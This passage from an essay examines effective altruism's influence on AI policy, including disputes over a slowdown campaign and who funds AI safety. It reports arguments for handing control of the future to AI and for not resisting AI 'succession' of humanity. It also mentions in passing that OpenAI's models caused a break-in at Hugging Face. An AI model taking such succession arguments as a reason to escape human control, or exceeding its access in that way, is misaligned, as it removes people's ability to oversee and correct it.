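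Some longtermist estimates do make this a serious worry. In MacAskill's illustration, a future in which humanity survives is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Suppose someone cared only about expected wellbeing and believed that AI systems with good values would raise this to 50%. That person should hand control to those systems even if doing so had a 79% chance of destroying everything of value, since a 21% chance of 50% is worth 10.5%, slightly more than 10%. MacAskill doesn't draw this conclusion, but Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, has argued for eventually handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs".

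Utilitarians have a good answer as long as people can still change their minds. An AI with arbitrary goals wouldn't produce much wellbeing for anyone, so utilitarians need alignment to work as much as everyone else does. If the future is as long as they think, they also lose almost nothing by spending another century making sure that it does. This answer doesn't work for someone who believes that human control is about to become permanent.

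Hendrycks shows that people with ties to the movement hold important jobs, and that some philosophers defend views most people would find appalling. Those philosophers mostly work outside AI companies. He accepts that perhaps none of the employees he names would endorse human extinction, so his claim that they might risk it is an inference. His only estimate of how common such views are comes from the researcher Andrew Critch, who guesses that about 10% of AI professionals would accept extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because it would be fitter to survive.

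Two prominent figures in AI seem willing to let it supplant humanity, an outcome effective altruists have spent years trying to prevent. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the computer scientist Richard Sutton has said that "we should not resist succession" by AI, and Google's co-founder Larry Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to protect humanity from it as "speciesist".

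Hendrycks suggests that the government could eventually block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies. That would mean judging engineers by their moral philosophy. It would be fairer, and probably more effective, to make sure no employee can release a powerful system alone.

### Is the slowdown campaign a plot?

The Trump administration and its allies accuse the movement of having too much power over AI companies and politicians. The *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper, claims in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) to have found evidence of a "premeditated effort" to build support for a slowdown.

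Much of what Wang reports is on the public record. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the employees' letter in July. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Anthropic ranks first or second among campaign contributors to two congressmen who introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

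The connections don't show a plot. Hedley joined Longview in 2024, more than a year after FTX collapsed. OpenAI's own models caused the break-in that set off the campaign, and campaigners for any cause respond quickly to news that helps them. Wang also says the letter called on the government to slow AI down, but the letter asked for help developing the tools to do so later.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon had long feared AI and that his resignation was part of an organised media strategy. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. If so, the organised publicity is a reason to doubt the story of a sudden change of heart, but not the warning itself.

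David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, talks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations tied to effective altruism. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Regulatory capture happens when companies get rules that serve their own interests, such as rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

The suspicion has some basis. Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. When a draft bill of Anthropic's leaked in October, Mowshowitz criticised it for overriding so much state law that passing no bill might have been as good. Amodei's November plan would leave state laws alone, and its waiting periods would affect leading companies such as Anthropic most. But licences and tests could still protect these companies from new competitors if Congress applied the rules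 to small developers.

Mowshowitz's criticism also counts against the idea of a coordinated campaign, since he, Soares and Lifland all fear AI and have all publicly attacked Anthropic's plans. Sacks and Williams could both be partly right, because a company can lobby for rules on the whole industry while opposing a halt that would hurt its business. But their claims about the movement as a whole conflict, since it can't be both trying to stop AI and unwilling to do so.

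### Who chose them to decide?

Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence software company Palantir, compares effective altruists to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026) argues that effective altruists claim special insight into the future and expect everyone else to obey. Palantir sells AI to governments and would lose business under strict limits on AI, but whether the objection is right doesn't depend on who makes it.

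Effective altruists aren't representative of humanity. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey in which 69% were male, 75% were white and 70% leaned left, with an average age of 32. The largest donors are a few people who made fortunes in technology. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) charges that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. This is a fair worry about AI safety, where funders, researchers and advocates often know one another, but it's a poor description of the grants that buy bednets for millions of Nigerians.

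A slowdown would need laws or treaties, which effective altruists can propose but can't impose. They have to persuade people in public, as the AI researcher David Krueger did when he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that governments could stop the race by controlling chips, according to openparliament.ca. President Trump rejected an international slowdown within days of Altman and Amodei warning that one was needed. The public is more sympathetic. In a *Politico* poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

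Leaving AI to the market would let a few companies decide how much risk everyone else runs, which is no more democratic. Those companies' supporters lobby too. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI laws, began in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

This answer applies much better to laws than to grants. Nobody votes on which researchers Coefficient Giving funds, what Anthropic teaches Claude to value, or how seven people will give away $112 billion. Philanthropists have always had this kind of power, but in this case it could influence which experts Congress hears from and which policies those experts have had time to develop. Publishing grants and conflicts of interest would help outsiders judge the experts' advice, as would funding critics who think the whole approach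 is wrong and letting people outside the movement choose some of the grant recipients.
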